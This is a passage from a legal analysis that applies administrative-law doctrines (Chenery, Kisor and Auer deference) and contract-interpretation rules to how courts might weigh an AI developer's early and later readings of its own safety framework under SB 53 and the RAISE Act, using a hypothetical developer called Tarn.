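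Roberts's distinction applies to Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose safety committee decided in May that an earlier outside test of its filter satisfied the framework. If Tarn's lawyers had argued in August that "the safeguards" in the disputed sentence meant the filter itself, and that the filter had not changed since the test, they would have been elaborating on the committee's reading. They actually argued that a sale to 200 customers was a "limited preview" and not a deployment. An argument that works equally well when the original explanation is false is almost certainly a new one, and this argument concerns a different word and would succeed even if nobody had ever tested the filter.

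The government complained that a second decision would be an empty formality, since everyone knew what Nielsen thought. Roberts replied that the formality gives the public a chance to respond in time and makes the agency answerable for the decision it actually took. He added that it gives courts some assurance that a reason is more than a convenient position for a lawsuit, and spares the parties from "chas[ing] a moving target". Three district courts had arguably had to chase one, since they had found flaws in the original explanation before the case reached the justices.

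Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in his partial dissent that the majority had misunderstood the rule. In his view, it stops courts from relying on explanations by lawyers or judges, but allows later explanations by the responsible official. Nielsen headed the department, so he thought her memorandum should have counted. He also found it odd to exclude an official explanation for being late and then send the case back so the same department could give an even later one. He accepted that *Overton Park* and *Camp v. Pitts* might justify a stricter approach when an agency decides an individual case, because such a case concerns past events and one person's rights, but DACA's termination was a general policy with continuing effect.

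Roberts answered that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker", and that *Overton Park* itself had rejected affidavits from officials. That is a fair reading, although the Court in that case also allowed for late findings by the Secretary. Both sides cited the same appeals court decision, *Alpharma v. Leavitt* (2006). Roberts cited it to show that an agency may expand on a brief explanation, and Kavanaugh to show that the rule does not bar an explanation just because it comes later. Kavanaugh's complaint about delay has merit, because DHS could have reissued Nielsen's reasons the next day as a new decision. But Nielsen would then have had to take responsibility for ending the program, on grounds that critics could attack, and could not have presented it as her predecessor's decision.

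Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Chris Walker, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, saw a newly vigorous Chenery rule. *DACA Case*, an article published by the Cato Institute, described Roberts's reading as broad and possibly strained. Eidelson (2020), who co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers, defended the refusal to consider Nielsen's reasons in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*.

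A second immigration dispute showed that an agency could take the option Roberts had described and issue a new decision. DHS tried in June 2021 to end a policy that made many asylum seekers wait in Mexico, and a court set its decision aside. In October it issued a new memorandum that ended the policy again and gave fuller reasons. *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal* argued that this memorandum was a new agency action and therefore not a post hoc rationalization under *Regents*. The Supreme Court agreed in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that DHS had made a new decision, which Nielsen had not done in the earlier dispute.

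The disagreement between Roberts and Kavanaugh would matter a great deal for a company. Under Kavanaugh's version of the rule, Tarn could rely on the "limited preview" argument if its safety committee adopted it in a September memo. The committee would be the right body to give that reason, but it would know about the complaint and the subpoena, and the same lawyers might well write the memo. A rule aimed at readings that people adopt under threat of a lawsuit has to depend on when they adopted them, as Roberts's does.

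### When a court does not send the case back

When an agency's stated reasons fail, a court normally sends the case back to the agency (remand). *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) concerned the former head of a Michigan bank whom the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had barred from banking and fined $125,000 for mismanaging a loan relationship. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's decision but upheld the sanctions because, on its own review of the record, it concluded that the evidence supported them. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument, holding that the appeals court should have sent the case back instead of affirming on a legal rationale the FDIC had not adopted.

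Willamette Law Online's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) quotes the justices as saying that remand is the proper course "except in rare circumstances". As one such exception, they acknowledged that a court may keep the case if there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do with it, a phrase that Yale Journal on Regulation's *Chenery in the Trenches* also quotes.

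That exception is hard to reconcile with another rule. Congress has told courts reviewing agencies to consider whether an error caused any prejudice. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court equated this with the harmless-error rule in ordinary civil cases, under which a mistake that made no difference does not undo a judgment. Nicholas Bagley, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Court decided *Sanders* without citing Chenery and decided *Calcutt* without mentioning prejudicial error. Judge Henry Friendly addressed the same difficulty in *Chenery Revisited* (1969) by asking whether there was a significant chance that the agency would have decided differently without the error. His test lets a court refuse to remand with less certainty than *Calcutt* requires.

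The Supreme Court confronted the conflict in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had not considered two companies' marketing plans before refusing to let them sell new e-cigarette products. The agency said the omission was harmless because nothing in the plans could have made up for other defects in the applications. As Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains, the appeals court rejected this argument because it read *Calcutt* to require a remand unless the law obliged the agency to reach the same result. Justice Samuel Alito found that reading too strong, since earlier cases had excused errors that plainly had no bearing on the outcome. All nine justices agreed to vacate the appeals court's judgment, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

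Alito did not replace *Calcutt* with a general test. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that, under the opinion, a remand may still be appropriate even when it is proven that the agency would have reached the same result, and that the limits of harmless error remain unclear. Courts may therefore excuse some bad explanations, but they still cannot substitute their own just because they like the result.

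### The rule in California and New York

Chenery is a rule of federal administrative law, and a lawsuit under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would raise questions of state law. California and New York have comparable rules for their own agencies. In *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), a zoning variance case, the California Supreme Court required agencies that decide individual cases to make findings that connect the evidence to the decision, so that a reviewing court can follow the reasoning. New York's highest court adopted a rule closer to Chenery in *Scherbyn v. Wayne-Finger Lakes Board of Cooperative Educational Services* (1991), holding that a court must judge an administrative decision on the grounds the agency invoked and cannot uphold it by substituting better ones.

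Neither case governs a private company that the Attorney General sues. *Scherbyn* could matter if New York's new AI office fined a developer, for example over a missing registration statement, and the developer challenged the fine. The office would have to defend its decision on the grounds it gave when it imposed the fine. A court could hold the developer to a similar rule about its framework only by analogy.

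### Whether the reasons for the rule reach a developer

A developer accused of breaking its own framework resembles both sides in Chenery. It sets a standard and applies it, as the SEC did, but it is also a private party that stands to lose money because of a public body's decision, as the managers were. How far the rule should extend to developers depends on which of these similarities the rule's justifications rely on.

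One justification for the rule is that an agency exercises power delegated by Congress. Courts uphold a statute if any legitimate reason supports it, whether or not Congress had that reason in mind, and they affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Kevin Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, argues from the contrast with agencies that the rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers. He argues that it belongs with the constitutional limits on delegation, because Congress may give an agency broad discretion only if the agency openly states its grounds for using it.

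Little of this applies to a company. Tarn needs no grant of public power to sell software, and a business does not normally have to justify a lawful sale. The best reply is that SB 53 leaves developers to choose thresholds and safeguards that a legislature or agency would choose in many other industries, so a framework is a kind of delegated regulation. That is a fair description of how a developer writes its framework, but it fits less well once the framework is in force. The statute then requires the developer to comply with the framework, and the Legislature did not give the developer sole authority to decide whether it has complied.

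Frankfurter's distinction between law and judgment supports the same conclusion. A court can ordinarily decide for itself what a binding document requires without taking over anyone else's function. But when a framework leaves it to the safety committee to find the remaining risk acceptable, and the committee never made that finding, neither a judge nor the company's lawyers can make it for the committee six months later. Chenery's reasoning applies almost exactly here, though a court could reach this result from the framework's own words without relying on administrative law.

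The accountability justification applies better to AI developers. Roberts wanted the public to be able to respond to an agency's reasons in time, and California and New York made developers publish their frameworks partly so that outsiders could check them. If Tarn had announced in January that a sale to 200 customers was not a deployment, researchers and the Attorney General could have objected before the model came out. Tarn avoided that scrutiny by raising the point in August. But neither statute requires a developer to record or publish each interpretation of its framework, so a court that refused to hear any unrecorded reading would be enforcing a duty the legislatures did not create. Federal agencies, by contrast, work under a statute that courts have long understood to require reasoned decisions.

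The courts' limited role, which Friendly's test also respects, gives almost no support for extending the rule. A court reviewing an agency usually works from the agency's record and asks whether the agency acted reasonably. If the court invents reasons, it takes over the agency's work. A court hearing a penalty suit takes evidence and decides what the framework meant and what the developer did. The developer's May explanation may help, but the court does not need it. The moving-target problem does arise in such a suit, but courts can address it with procedural tools such as deadlines for raising defenses and orders to disclose documents.

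Roberts's worry about convenient litigating positions applies fully to companies, because a developer facing a penalty has at least as much reason as an agency to read an old sentence in its own favor. That is a reason to view a late reading with suspicion, as *Overton Park* called for with late findings, but it is not by itself a reason to ignore the reading, which can still be checked against the text.

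The lack of a remand is the most serious obstacle. Agency law tolerates excluding an agency's later reasons because doing so usually causes only delay. The SEC lost in 1943 and obtained the result it wanted by 1947, and DHS remained free to end DACA after *Regents*. Even in *Calcutt*, where the FDIC had imposed a fine, the case returned to the FDIC, which could consider the fine again. The Attorney General's suit against Tarn involves no earlier agency decision to send back, and the court cannot ask Tarn's committee to decide again whether the May release was permissible. If the court excluded the "limited preview" reading and that reading was correct, Tarn would pay a penalty for a release that its framework allowed.

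Supporters of extending the rule can answer that the developer could easily have protected itself. It chose the framework's wording, knew the model was being released, and could have preserved the argument with a paragraph in the committee's memo. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people "must turn square corners" when they deal with the government, and Roberts quoted the line in *Regents* before insisting that the government owes the people the same care. A company that the state has allowed to write its own safety rules has less excuse than most for carelessness. This is a good argument for drawing an inference against Tarn when its memo omits a reason, but a weaker one for a penalty, because a release can comply with the framework even if the people who approved it gave a bad reason or none.

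A developer has something like an agency's power to decide afresh, but only for the future. Tarn could amend its framework in August to exempt limited previews, and the exemption would apply to its next model. The court would still judge the May release by the sentence Tarn published in January.

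## Kisor: no deference to a reading adopted for a lawsuit

Federal courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own regulation even when they might have read the text differently. The Supreme Court set out the fullest list of conditions for doing so in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). One condition excludes a reading that the agency adopted to defend itself in a lawsuit. A court might borrow these conditions to decide which of an AI developer's readings of its own safety framework to trust.

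### A veteran's claim and the word "relevant"

James Kisor, a Marine who served in Vietnam, applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for disability benefits in 1982. He said he had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a battle called Operation Harvest Moon. The VA's psychiatrist noted that Kisor had been in the battle but found that he did not have the disorder, so the VA turned him down. In 2006, he asked the VA to reopen his claim. A new psychiatric report supported him, and the VA granted benefits, but only from 2006.

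A VA regulation allowed the agency to pay for the earlier years if it found "relevant official service department records" that it had not considered the first time. Kisor had two new records, both confirming that he took part in the operation. A single judge of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the VA, decided they were not relevant. The VA had rejected the 1982 claim because Kisor lacked a diagnosis, and the records had no bearing on that. Kisor argued that a record could be relevant to some other requirement for benefits, even one the VA had never disputed.

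The appeals court found both readings reasonable, called the regulation ambiguous and accepted the Board's reading. It applied Auer deference, which began with a wartime price-control case, *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945). Under *Seminole Rock*, an agency's reading of an unclear regulation controls unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". Kisor asked the Supreme Court to abolish the doctrine.

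The Court voted five to four to keep Auer deference, although all nine justices agreed to set aside the judgment against Kisor. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, presumed that when Congress gives an agency power to write rules, it also wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in them. She reasoned that the agency knows what it meant, has the expertise to make policy choices the text leaves open, and can give one answer for the whole country. Only three justices joined that defense. Chief Justice Roberts cast the fifth vote to avoid overruling a long line of precedents, and he also joined Kagan's account of the doctrine's limits.

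### The conditions for deference

A court must first try to resolve the ambiguity itself, using the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose. If only one reasonable meaning remains, the court applies it, even if the agency prefers another. The appeals court had skipped most of this analysis. It noted that each side thought the text plainly favored it and that neither position seemed unreasonable. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to make the regulation genuinely ambiguous.

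If real ambiguity remains, the agency's reading must be one of the meanings the text leaves open. Kagan stressed that an agency can fail this test.

The reading must also be the agency's official position. It must come from people who make policy on the subject, in a kind of document that the agency uses for that purpose. It doesn't have to come from the head of the agency, and the Court had once deferred to staff memoranda published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Kagan gave examples from lower courts of statements that did not qualify: a mid-level official's speech, an informal memo about a telephone call between employees, and guides that the agency had said were not authoritative.

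The agency's expertise must have some bearing on the question. An agency that regulates airport security is better placed than a judge to decide whether a jar of pâté counts as a liquid or gel. A judge needs less help with a simple term of property law or a dispute about attorney's fees.

Finally, the reading must reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment". A court should not defer to a "convenient litigating position" or to a post hoc rationalization offered to defend the agency's past actions. It also should not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people who must obey the regulation, even if the agency announced it outside a lawsuit. Courts rarely defer to a reading that contradicts the agency's earlier one.

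The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to apply these conditions. The government's own lawyer had questioned whether one of them was met, since a single Board member's ruling might not represent the view of the VA as a whole. He told the justices that the Board's roughly 100 members decide cases individually, about 80,000 a year in total, and that none of their decisions is a precedent.

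### What makes a litigating position convenient

The phrase "convenient litigating position" comes from the Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed the wage index it used to limit Medicare payments to hospitals. A court later held the new index invalid because the department had not first given the public notice and a chance to comment (Quimbee, *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*). In 1984 the department reissued the rule, applied it to the earlier period and demanded money back from the hospitals. Its lawyers argued that a clause of the Medicare Act allowed retroactive rules, although the department had read that clause more narrowly in previous cases. The Court refused to defer to that argument. *Bowen* was about a statute, but later decisions applied the phrase to an agency's reading of its own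 regulations.

In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a reading is not a mere litigating position just because the agency first announces it while enforcing a rule. A Labor Department inspector had found 28 employees of a steel company wearing respirators that fitted too loosely to keep out carcinogenic fumes. He issued a citation with a $10,000 penalty under a regulation that required a "respiratory protection program". The company contested the citation before a separate commission, which thought this regulation required only training and a different one covered fit. The Court rejected the company's argument that any reading the Secretary of Labor put forward in a penalty case was only a litigating position.

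The Supreme Court disagreed. A citation is an official act in a form that Congress established, so a reading in it is part of the agency's action. The Court distinguished this from an after-the-fact rationalization that an agency's lawyers raise for the first time on appeal. It added that an agency that uses a citation to announce a new reading may not have given employers adequate notice.

In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court deferred to the Department of Labor's reading of its own regulations even though that reading came from a legal brief. Police officers were claiming overtime pay, which they could not have if they were on a salary. Under the regulations, whether they counted as salaried depended partly on whether their pay was "subject to" reductions for poor performance or misconduct. A police manual allowed such reductions, but appeals courts disagreed about whether the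 employer also had to make them in practice. The Court asked the department for its view and accepted the answer. The department was not a party and had no decision of its own to defend. Ballotpedia's *Auer v. Robbins* quotes the Court's conclusion that there was "simply no reason to suspect" that the reading was anything other than the department's considered judgment.

The department tried to use a brief in the same way at the Supreme Court in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012), and lost. Two former employees of a drug company sued for overtime. Their job had been to visit doctors and persuade them to prescribe the company's drugs, and the company said this made them "outside salesmen", who have no right to overtime. From 2009 the department filed briefs in such cases arguing that these employees did not make sales. At first it said that a sale required a "consummated transaction".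 After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the department said that an employee must transfer title to the goods. When the justices pressed its lawyer at the hearing, the department suggested that transferring possession might also be enough.

Drug companies had treated these employees as salesmen for decades. The industry employed about 90,000 of them, and the department had never taken action against it or suggested it was breaking the law. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a majority of five, thought the only plausible explanation for this inaction was that the department had accepted the practice. If the Supreme Court had deferred to the new reading, companies could have owed large sums for conduct long before the department announced it.

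The department therefore lost deference in *Christopher* mainly because of unfair surprise. Alito did not find that the department had invented its reading for convenience, and it was not a party to the case. He also wrote that courts ordinarily defer to a reading in a legal brief. The law had changed a good deal by the time Kagan wrote, seven years later, that the general rule is not to defer to a reading that first appears in a brief. She treated *Auer* as an exception that depended on its circumstances.

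### Close to the text or close to the decision

A reading that does not qualify for deference can still persuade a court. The Supreme Court held in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) that the weight of an agency's reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. In *Kisor*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted to replace Auer deference with this approach. He wrote that courts had traditionally respected a government reading if officials adopted it at roughly the time of enactment and kept to it afterwards.

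The Supreme Court also treated the history of an agency's reading as relevant in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they may find an agency's reading especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has not changed it since.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but it encouraged people who want the Court to do so. In a pending criminal case, the Court is considering whether courts must defer to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The appeals courts disagree about how *Kisor* affects that commentary, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States* urged the justices to go further and overrule both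 *Kisor* and *Auer*. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that the justices seemed skeptical of ending that deference when they heard the case on October 13, 2026. The Supreme Court's docket, *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), showed no decision by December 2.

Judges in these cases who call a reading "contemporaneous" usually mean that the agency adopted it at about the same time as the text. A developer's contemporaneous reading instead dates from the disputed decision, which may come months or years after the text. A reading adopted close to the text is evidence of what the words meant to the people who wrote them, while one adopted close to the decision is evidence that it actually guided the people who made that decision.

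The safety committee at Tarn, the hypothetical developer, accepted an old outside test in May. If Tarn's drafters expected in January that every model would need a new one, a judge who used the reading closest in time to the text would find Tarn in breach, while a judge who used the reading closest to the decision would find that it had complied.

OpenAI's note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card is another example. OpenAI wrote it close to the release, but ten months after the row it interprets. Kagan acknowledged that an author's explanation is less valuable as time passes, or when the author never considered the problem while drafting. Both limits may apply to the note, so on its own it is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

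### How Kisor differs from Chenery

Under *Kisor*, a court withholds deference from a reading of a text, while under the Chenery rule it refuses to rely on a reason that the agency did not give when it acted. Both rules disfavor post hoc rationalizations, and the Court in *Martin* cited *Burlington Truck Lines*, a case in the Chenery line, when it explained what a litigating position is. An agency that violates the Chenery rule cannot save its decision with the new reason, and the court normally sends the case back to the agency. But if an agency only loses deference, it can still persuade the court that its reading is correct.

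In *Christopher*, the Supreme Court refused *Auer* deference but still gave the department a full opportunity to persuade it, weighing the department's reading under *Skidmore*. The Court found the reading unpersuasive because the governing statute defines "sale" to include a consignment, in which goods go to a dealer without any transfer of title. It then worked out its own interpretation, under which the employees were salesmen.

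An agency can also satisfy the Chenery rule and still not earn deference. The Board gave its narrow reading of "relevant" as its reason for refusing Kisor's back payments, so the government offered no new reason when it defended that reading in court. But the reading might not deserve deference, because it came from one Board member whose rulings set no precedent. In *Auer*, the department's reading first appeared in a brief, but the Chenery rule did not apply because the Court was not reviewing a decision by the department.

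Both rules apply when an agency's lawyers defend its order with a new reading of a regulation. Suppose the agency fined a company based on one reading, and its lawyers later concede that the reading was wrong and offer another. The court owes the new reading no deference. Even if the court agrees with the new reading, it might send the case back because the agency did not base the fine on that reading.

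If a judge applied only *Kisor*, Tarn's lawyers could therefore keep arguing that a sale to 200 customers was a "limited preview" and not a deployment. They would have to persuade the judge that this was the best reading of the framework, and Tarn's authorship would not count in their favor. If the judge also extended the *Chenery* rule to Tarn, they could not rely on the argument even if it was right.

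### Applying the conditions to a developer

Tarn's "limited preview" argument would probably fail before a court considered timing. If the rest of the framework uses "deploy" in its ordinary sense, the word is not ambiguous enough to be read as excluding a paid release. The May reading has a better chance, since "the safeguards that apply to it" could mean the filter software itself or the filter as it works on the new model. The sentence's purpose favors requiring a new test, because a filter that stopped one model from helping hackers may not stop a more capable one.

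A court following *Kisor* would not take a developer's word that its framework is ambiguous. OpenAI described the wording of its framework as ambiguous in February 2026, but the court would have to examine the row, the neighboring columns and the appendix before agreeing. It would have less material to examine than it usually does for a federal regulation, because agencies normally publish a proposed rule, receive comments and explain the final version. A developer's drafting history is mostly private, and a court may see it only if the state obtains it during the lawsuit.

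The expertise condition favors developers on some questions, such as whether a benchmark measures long-range autonomy, because a company that builds and tests models knows more about that than a judge does. It doesn't favor them on whether a condition in one column of a table limits a duty in the next column, because that is an ordinary question of how to read a document.

The fair and considered judgment condition separates Tarn's two readings most clearly. The committee adopted the May reading as part of its decision to release the model, much as the Secretary of Labor adopted a reading in the citation in *Martin*. The lawyers' letter of August 2 has no similar status, because Tarn was answering an accusation and was not exercising any power that a legislature had given it. But a reading can predate a dispute and still not be well considered. If the committee wrote one sentence and never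 discussed the alternative, the memo is poor evidence of careful judgment, though it is still good evidence of what the committee believed.

Unfair surprise applies differently here because the developer is the one who must obey the framework. In *Christopher*, the Court protected companies from an agency's unexpected reading of its own rules. Tarn can hardly claim that its own interpretation surprised it, but that interpretation might surprise customers, outside researchers and the Attorney General, who read the published sentence and had no way of knowing that Tarn would exclude previews.

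A developer could still complain of surprise if the state's reading was the new one. If Tarn had published its interpretation, followed it openly for many years and heard no objection from the Attorney General, a sudden penalty would look somewhat like the liability the Court refused to impose in *Christopher*. The comparison would be imperfect because Tarn chose the words itself, while the drug companies had to guess what an agency's words meant. OpenAI's reading was far too recent to support this argument in 2026, when it had been public for less than a year.

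### Who can state the developer's reading

The requirement of an official position is the hardest to apply to a company, because no statute identifies who may interpret a framework. The best source is the framework itself, where a developer could use the required description of internal governance to name the person or committee that settles questions of meaning. If the framework names no one, the most plausible choice is the group with authority to approve a release, because it has to apply the text before the company can act.

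On that approach, the May memo from Tarn's safety committee could be an authoritative reading, but an engineer's chat message that "the old test should be fine" could not, even if the engineer had helped draft the framework. The message might be useful evidence of what the drafters meant, but whether the company had adopted that interpretation is a separate question.

At OpenAI, the clearest case of an official position would be a reading that the Safety Advisory Group recommended and leadership accepted. If the two disagreed, leadership's reading would probably be the official one, because leadership had the power to decide. There is also a strong case for treating a system card as official, since OpenAI publishes it in its own name as its account of a release. The case is weaker for an appendix that OpenAI calls illustrative, which resembles the guides that an agency had said were not authoritative.

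*Kisor* requires the right kind of document as well as a sufficiently senior speaker. Sam Altman's announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex was less guarded about the model's capabilities than the system card was, and a chief executive's short public comment could also conflict with a formal document about what the framework means. A court would have good reason to prefer the document, because the company is more likely to have reviewed it.

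Outside lawyers can argue for a company without having authority to decide what its policy means. Tarn's safety committee could formally adopt the "limited preview" reading in September to make it official. But Tarn would still have adopted the reading under threat of a penalty, so it would fail the condition of fair and considered judgment.

*Martin* raises a more basic difficulty, because the Court's reasons for deference do not all favor the same party under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Court deferred to the Secretary of Labor partly because the Secretary both wrote and enforced the safety standards. The Secretary knew their purpose, saw many more problems than the commission did, and was politically accountable for the whole program. SB 53 and the RAISE Act divide these roles. The developer writes the framework and knows its purpose, but the Attorney General enforces it, can compare many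 developers, and answers to the public.

### Why courts may owe a developer no deference

All of this assumes that a court would defer to a developer if it met the conditions. Auer deference depends on a presumption that Congress wanted the agency to settle ambiguities as part of its power to make law. Nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act suggests a similar presumption in favor of a developer that the state accuses of a violation. Developers have technical expertise and some insight into their own wording, but they are not accountable to voters. Deferring to each of them also would not produce one answer for the whole industry, because "deploy" could mean something different at every company.

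Deference would also reward vague drafting. Critics of *Auer*, including Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote it, came to worry that agencies would write unclear rules and interpret them later as they pleased. Kagan replied that nobody had found an agency that had written a vague regulation for this reason. Agencies want people to comply, the businesses they regulate press for precision, and a later administration can reinterpret a vague rule. These pressures are much weaker for a developer, because the framework restricts the developer itself, no separate regulated business is asking for clarity, and the developer's own management will usually control later interpretations. This doesn't prove that developers write vaguely on purpose, but it makes Kagan's answer less convincing for them.

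State law provides no obvious basis for deference either. California courts follow *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), which held that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances. An interpretation gets more weight if senior officials considered it carefully, and if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has maintained it consistently. These factors resemble those in *Skidmore* and concern public agencies. A court could consider them when assessing a developer's reading, but *Yamaha* does not require it to treat a private defendant as an agency.

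Without deference, the bar on convenient litigating positions has almost no effect. Gorsuch pointed out in *Kisor* that deference changes the result only when a judge thinks another reading is better. If the judge will adopt the best reading regardless, neither Tarn's May memo nor its August letter can control the outcome, so Tarn loses nothing when the letter is disqualified from deference. The memo may still be more persuasive than the letter, because the committee wrote it before anyone had accused the company, but a strong argument from the framework's text could overcome that advantage.

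The conditions in *Kisor* would matter more if lawmakers or a regulator decided that courts should defer to developers. New York's new AI office might try to do this by rule, although it may lack the power to tell courts how to read a framework. Such a rule could require courts to accept a developer's reasonable reading, but only if a named committee had adopted and recorded it before the release. Tarn might then win the case on the May memo, while the August letter would remain an argument that the judge could accept or reject.

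## How courts treat the earlier and later readings of private parties

Private parties in ordinary lawsuits aren't bound by anything like the Chenery rule, so a company can usually defend itself with any argument its lawyers find, however late they find it. Courts still pay attention to when a party adopted its reading, because an early reading can be evidence of what a text means and of what the party believed when it acted. The safety committee at Tarn, the hypothetical developer, wanted to release the model when it wrote on May 20 that an old outside test satisfied its framework. Its memo is therefore modest evidence of what the sentence about testing means, but much better evidence of what the committee believed that day.

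### Conduct before a dispute

When the parties to a contract disagree about its meaning, courts look at how the parties behaved before they had a reason to disagree. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 318. Interpretation* gives the state's standard jury instruction on this point and collects the cases behind it. Conduct is relevant if the parties knew the contract's terms and no controversy had yet arisen about their meaning. In one of those cases, from 1960, the court explained the rule with the proverb that actions speak louder than words.

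The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a $300 million dispute in *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008). Two scientists at City of Hope, a medical center, had worked out how to make proteins with synthetic DNA. Under a 1976 contract, Genentech owned the patents and paid royalties on its sales. Genentech later said it owed royalties on products that other companies made under its licenses only if they used DNA that City of Hope had supplied. City of Hope said this condition did not apply to licenses. The lawyers who had negotiated the contract gave the jury widely different accounts of what its provisions meant.

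City of Hope also proved that Genentech had concealed licenses from it. The court held that the jury could consider the concealment, because what a party does between signing a contract and disputing its meaning may show how it understood the words. City of Hope argued that Genentech would not have hidden the licenses if it had believed its own reading. The concealment also rebutted Genentech's argument that City of Hope had accepted that reading by never objecting. The court upheld the jury's award of $300,164,030 for breach of contract but struck out $200 million in punitive damages for unrelated reasons.

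New York courts give conduct at least as much weight. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Americas Insurance Co.* (1999), one insurer sought reimbursement of $1,650,825 from two others for a personal injury claim. Justice Sullivan wrote that the way parties perform a contract is the "most persuasive evidence" of what they agreed to. In 2008, a New York appellate court relied on that case in a dispute where a mother had accepted a father's support payments for more than 17 years without objecting.

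A reinsurance dispute shows a limit of the rule. *Gulf Ins. Co. v Transatlantic Reins. Co* (McGuire, 2009) concerned contracts that gave a reinsurer, Gerling, a 6.5 percent share of certain risks. Gulf, the insurer, said this meant 6.5 percent of all the risk it had taken on, while Gerling said it meant 6.5 percent of the 45 percent that Gulf had passed to its reinsurers as a group. For more than three years, Gerling had collected premiums and paid claims on the larger share. It stopped in April 2003, when Gulf billed its reinsurers for a $266 million settlement.

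McGuire held that the contracts plainly gave Gerling the smaller share, so three years of contrary conduct could not change their meaning. The conduct mattered only to Gulf's separate claim that both companies had made a mistake when they wrote their agreement down, and even there it was not conclusive. Gerling explained that an accounting employee had copied a broker's figures without consulting the contracts. Conduct shows how a company reads a document only if a responsible person acted deliberately, and an employee who copies figures may not have interpreted anything. But McGuire added that a jury might find Gerling's explanation too sudden and convenient to believe.

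Tarn's past practice would raise the same question. If it had commissioned a new outside test for each earlier model, a court would need to know whether the safety committee thought the framework required the tests or whether they happened only because the testing contract renewed every year.

The conduct must also relate to the text in dispute. Croskey (2008), in *Employers Reinsurance Co. v. Superior Court*, accepted that an insurer's performance of its policy can help to interpret that policy, but its performance of a later settlement agreement cannot. By analogy, what Tarn did under a 2026 framework with different wording would be poor evidence of what its 2027 sentence means. OpenAI's decision to leave the disputed safeguards requirement out of its May 2026 framework is also weak evidence of what the older document required.

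### A text with one author

Contract courts study conduct to find an intention that two parties shared, but a developer writes its framework alone. Under New York's commercial code, one side's repeated conduct counts as a course of performance only if the other side knew of it, had a chance to object and went along with it. Even then, the contract's express terms prevail if a court cannot reasonably reconcile them with the conduct, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the code.

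The other party's acceptance of a reading is informative because its interests are different. A buyer who keeps paying the higher of two prices a contract could require confirms the seller's reading at its own expense. A safety framework has no such counterparty. The Attorney General usually doesn't know how a developer has applied a particular sentence, so the state's failure to object hardly shows agreement. It would be stronger evidence if the developer had published its reading and the state had known about it for years.

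An insurance policy is a closer comparison, because the insurer normally writes it and then applies it to claims. In a 2024 case published by the New York Courts, policyholders pointed out that their insurers had covered 12 similar claims before refusing theirs. They argued that this "practical construction" of the policy bound the insurers, and the appellate judges held that the issue needed a trial. The policyholders were using the insurers' conduct against them, and an insurer that cited its own refusals of 12 similar claims would be unlikely to get the same credit for consistency.

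Conduct is therefore more convincing when it goes against the developer's interest. Suppose Tarn had paid for a new test on each of its last three Level 3 models and lost six weeks each time. That would be good evidence that it thought the framework required the tests. If it had skipped them, the evidence would be weak, because a company ignoring its framework would have done the same. Courts should still be careful with conduct that goes against a developer's interest, since developers sometimes do more than they think they must. OpenAI, for example, applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex only as a precaution. If courts treated every precaution as an admission, developers would have a reason to take fewer of them.

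In *City of Hope*, the California Supreme Court approved a jury instruction that if a contract is still uncertain after all the evidence is considered, the uncertainty counts against the party who caused it. The instruction came almost word for word from the state's Civil Code. Genentech objected that the two sides had negotiated the contract together, but the court held that the rule still applied. A developer causes all the uncertainty in its own framework, so the case for applying the rule seems stronger there. Tarn could reply that a framework is not a contract, and that courts traditionally read penalty laws narrowly. But that tradition protects people from unclear laws, and Tarn wrote the unclear text itself.

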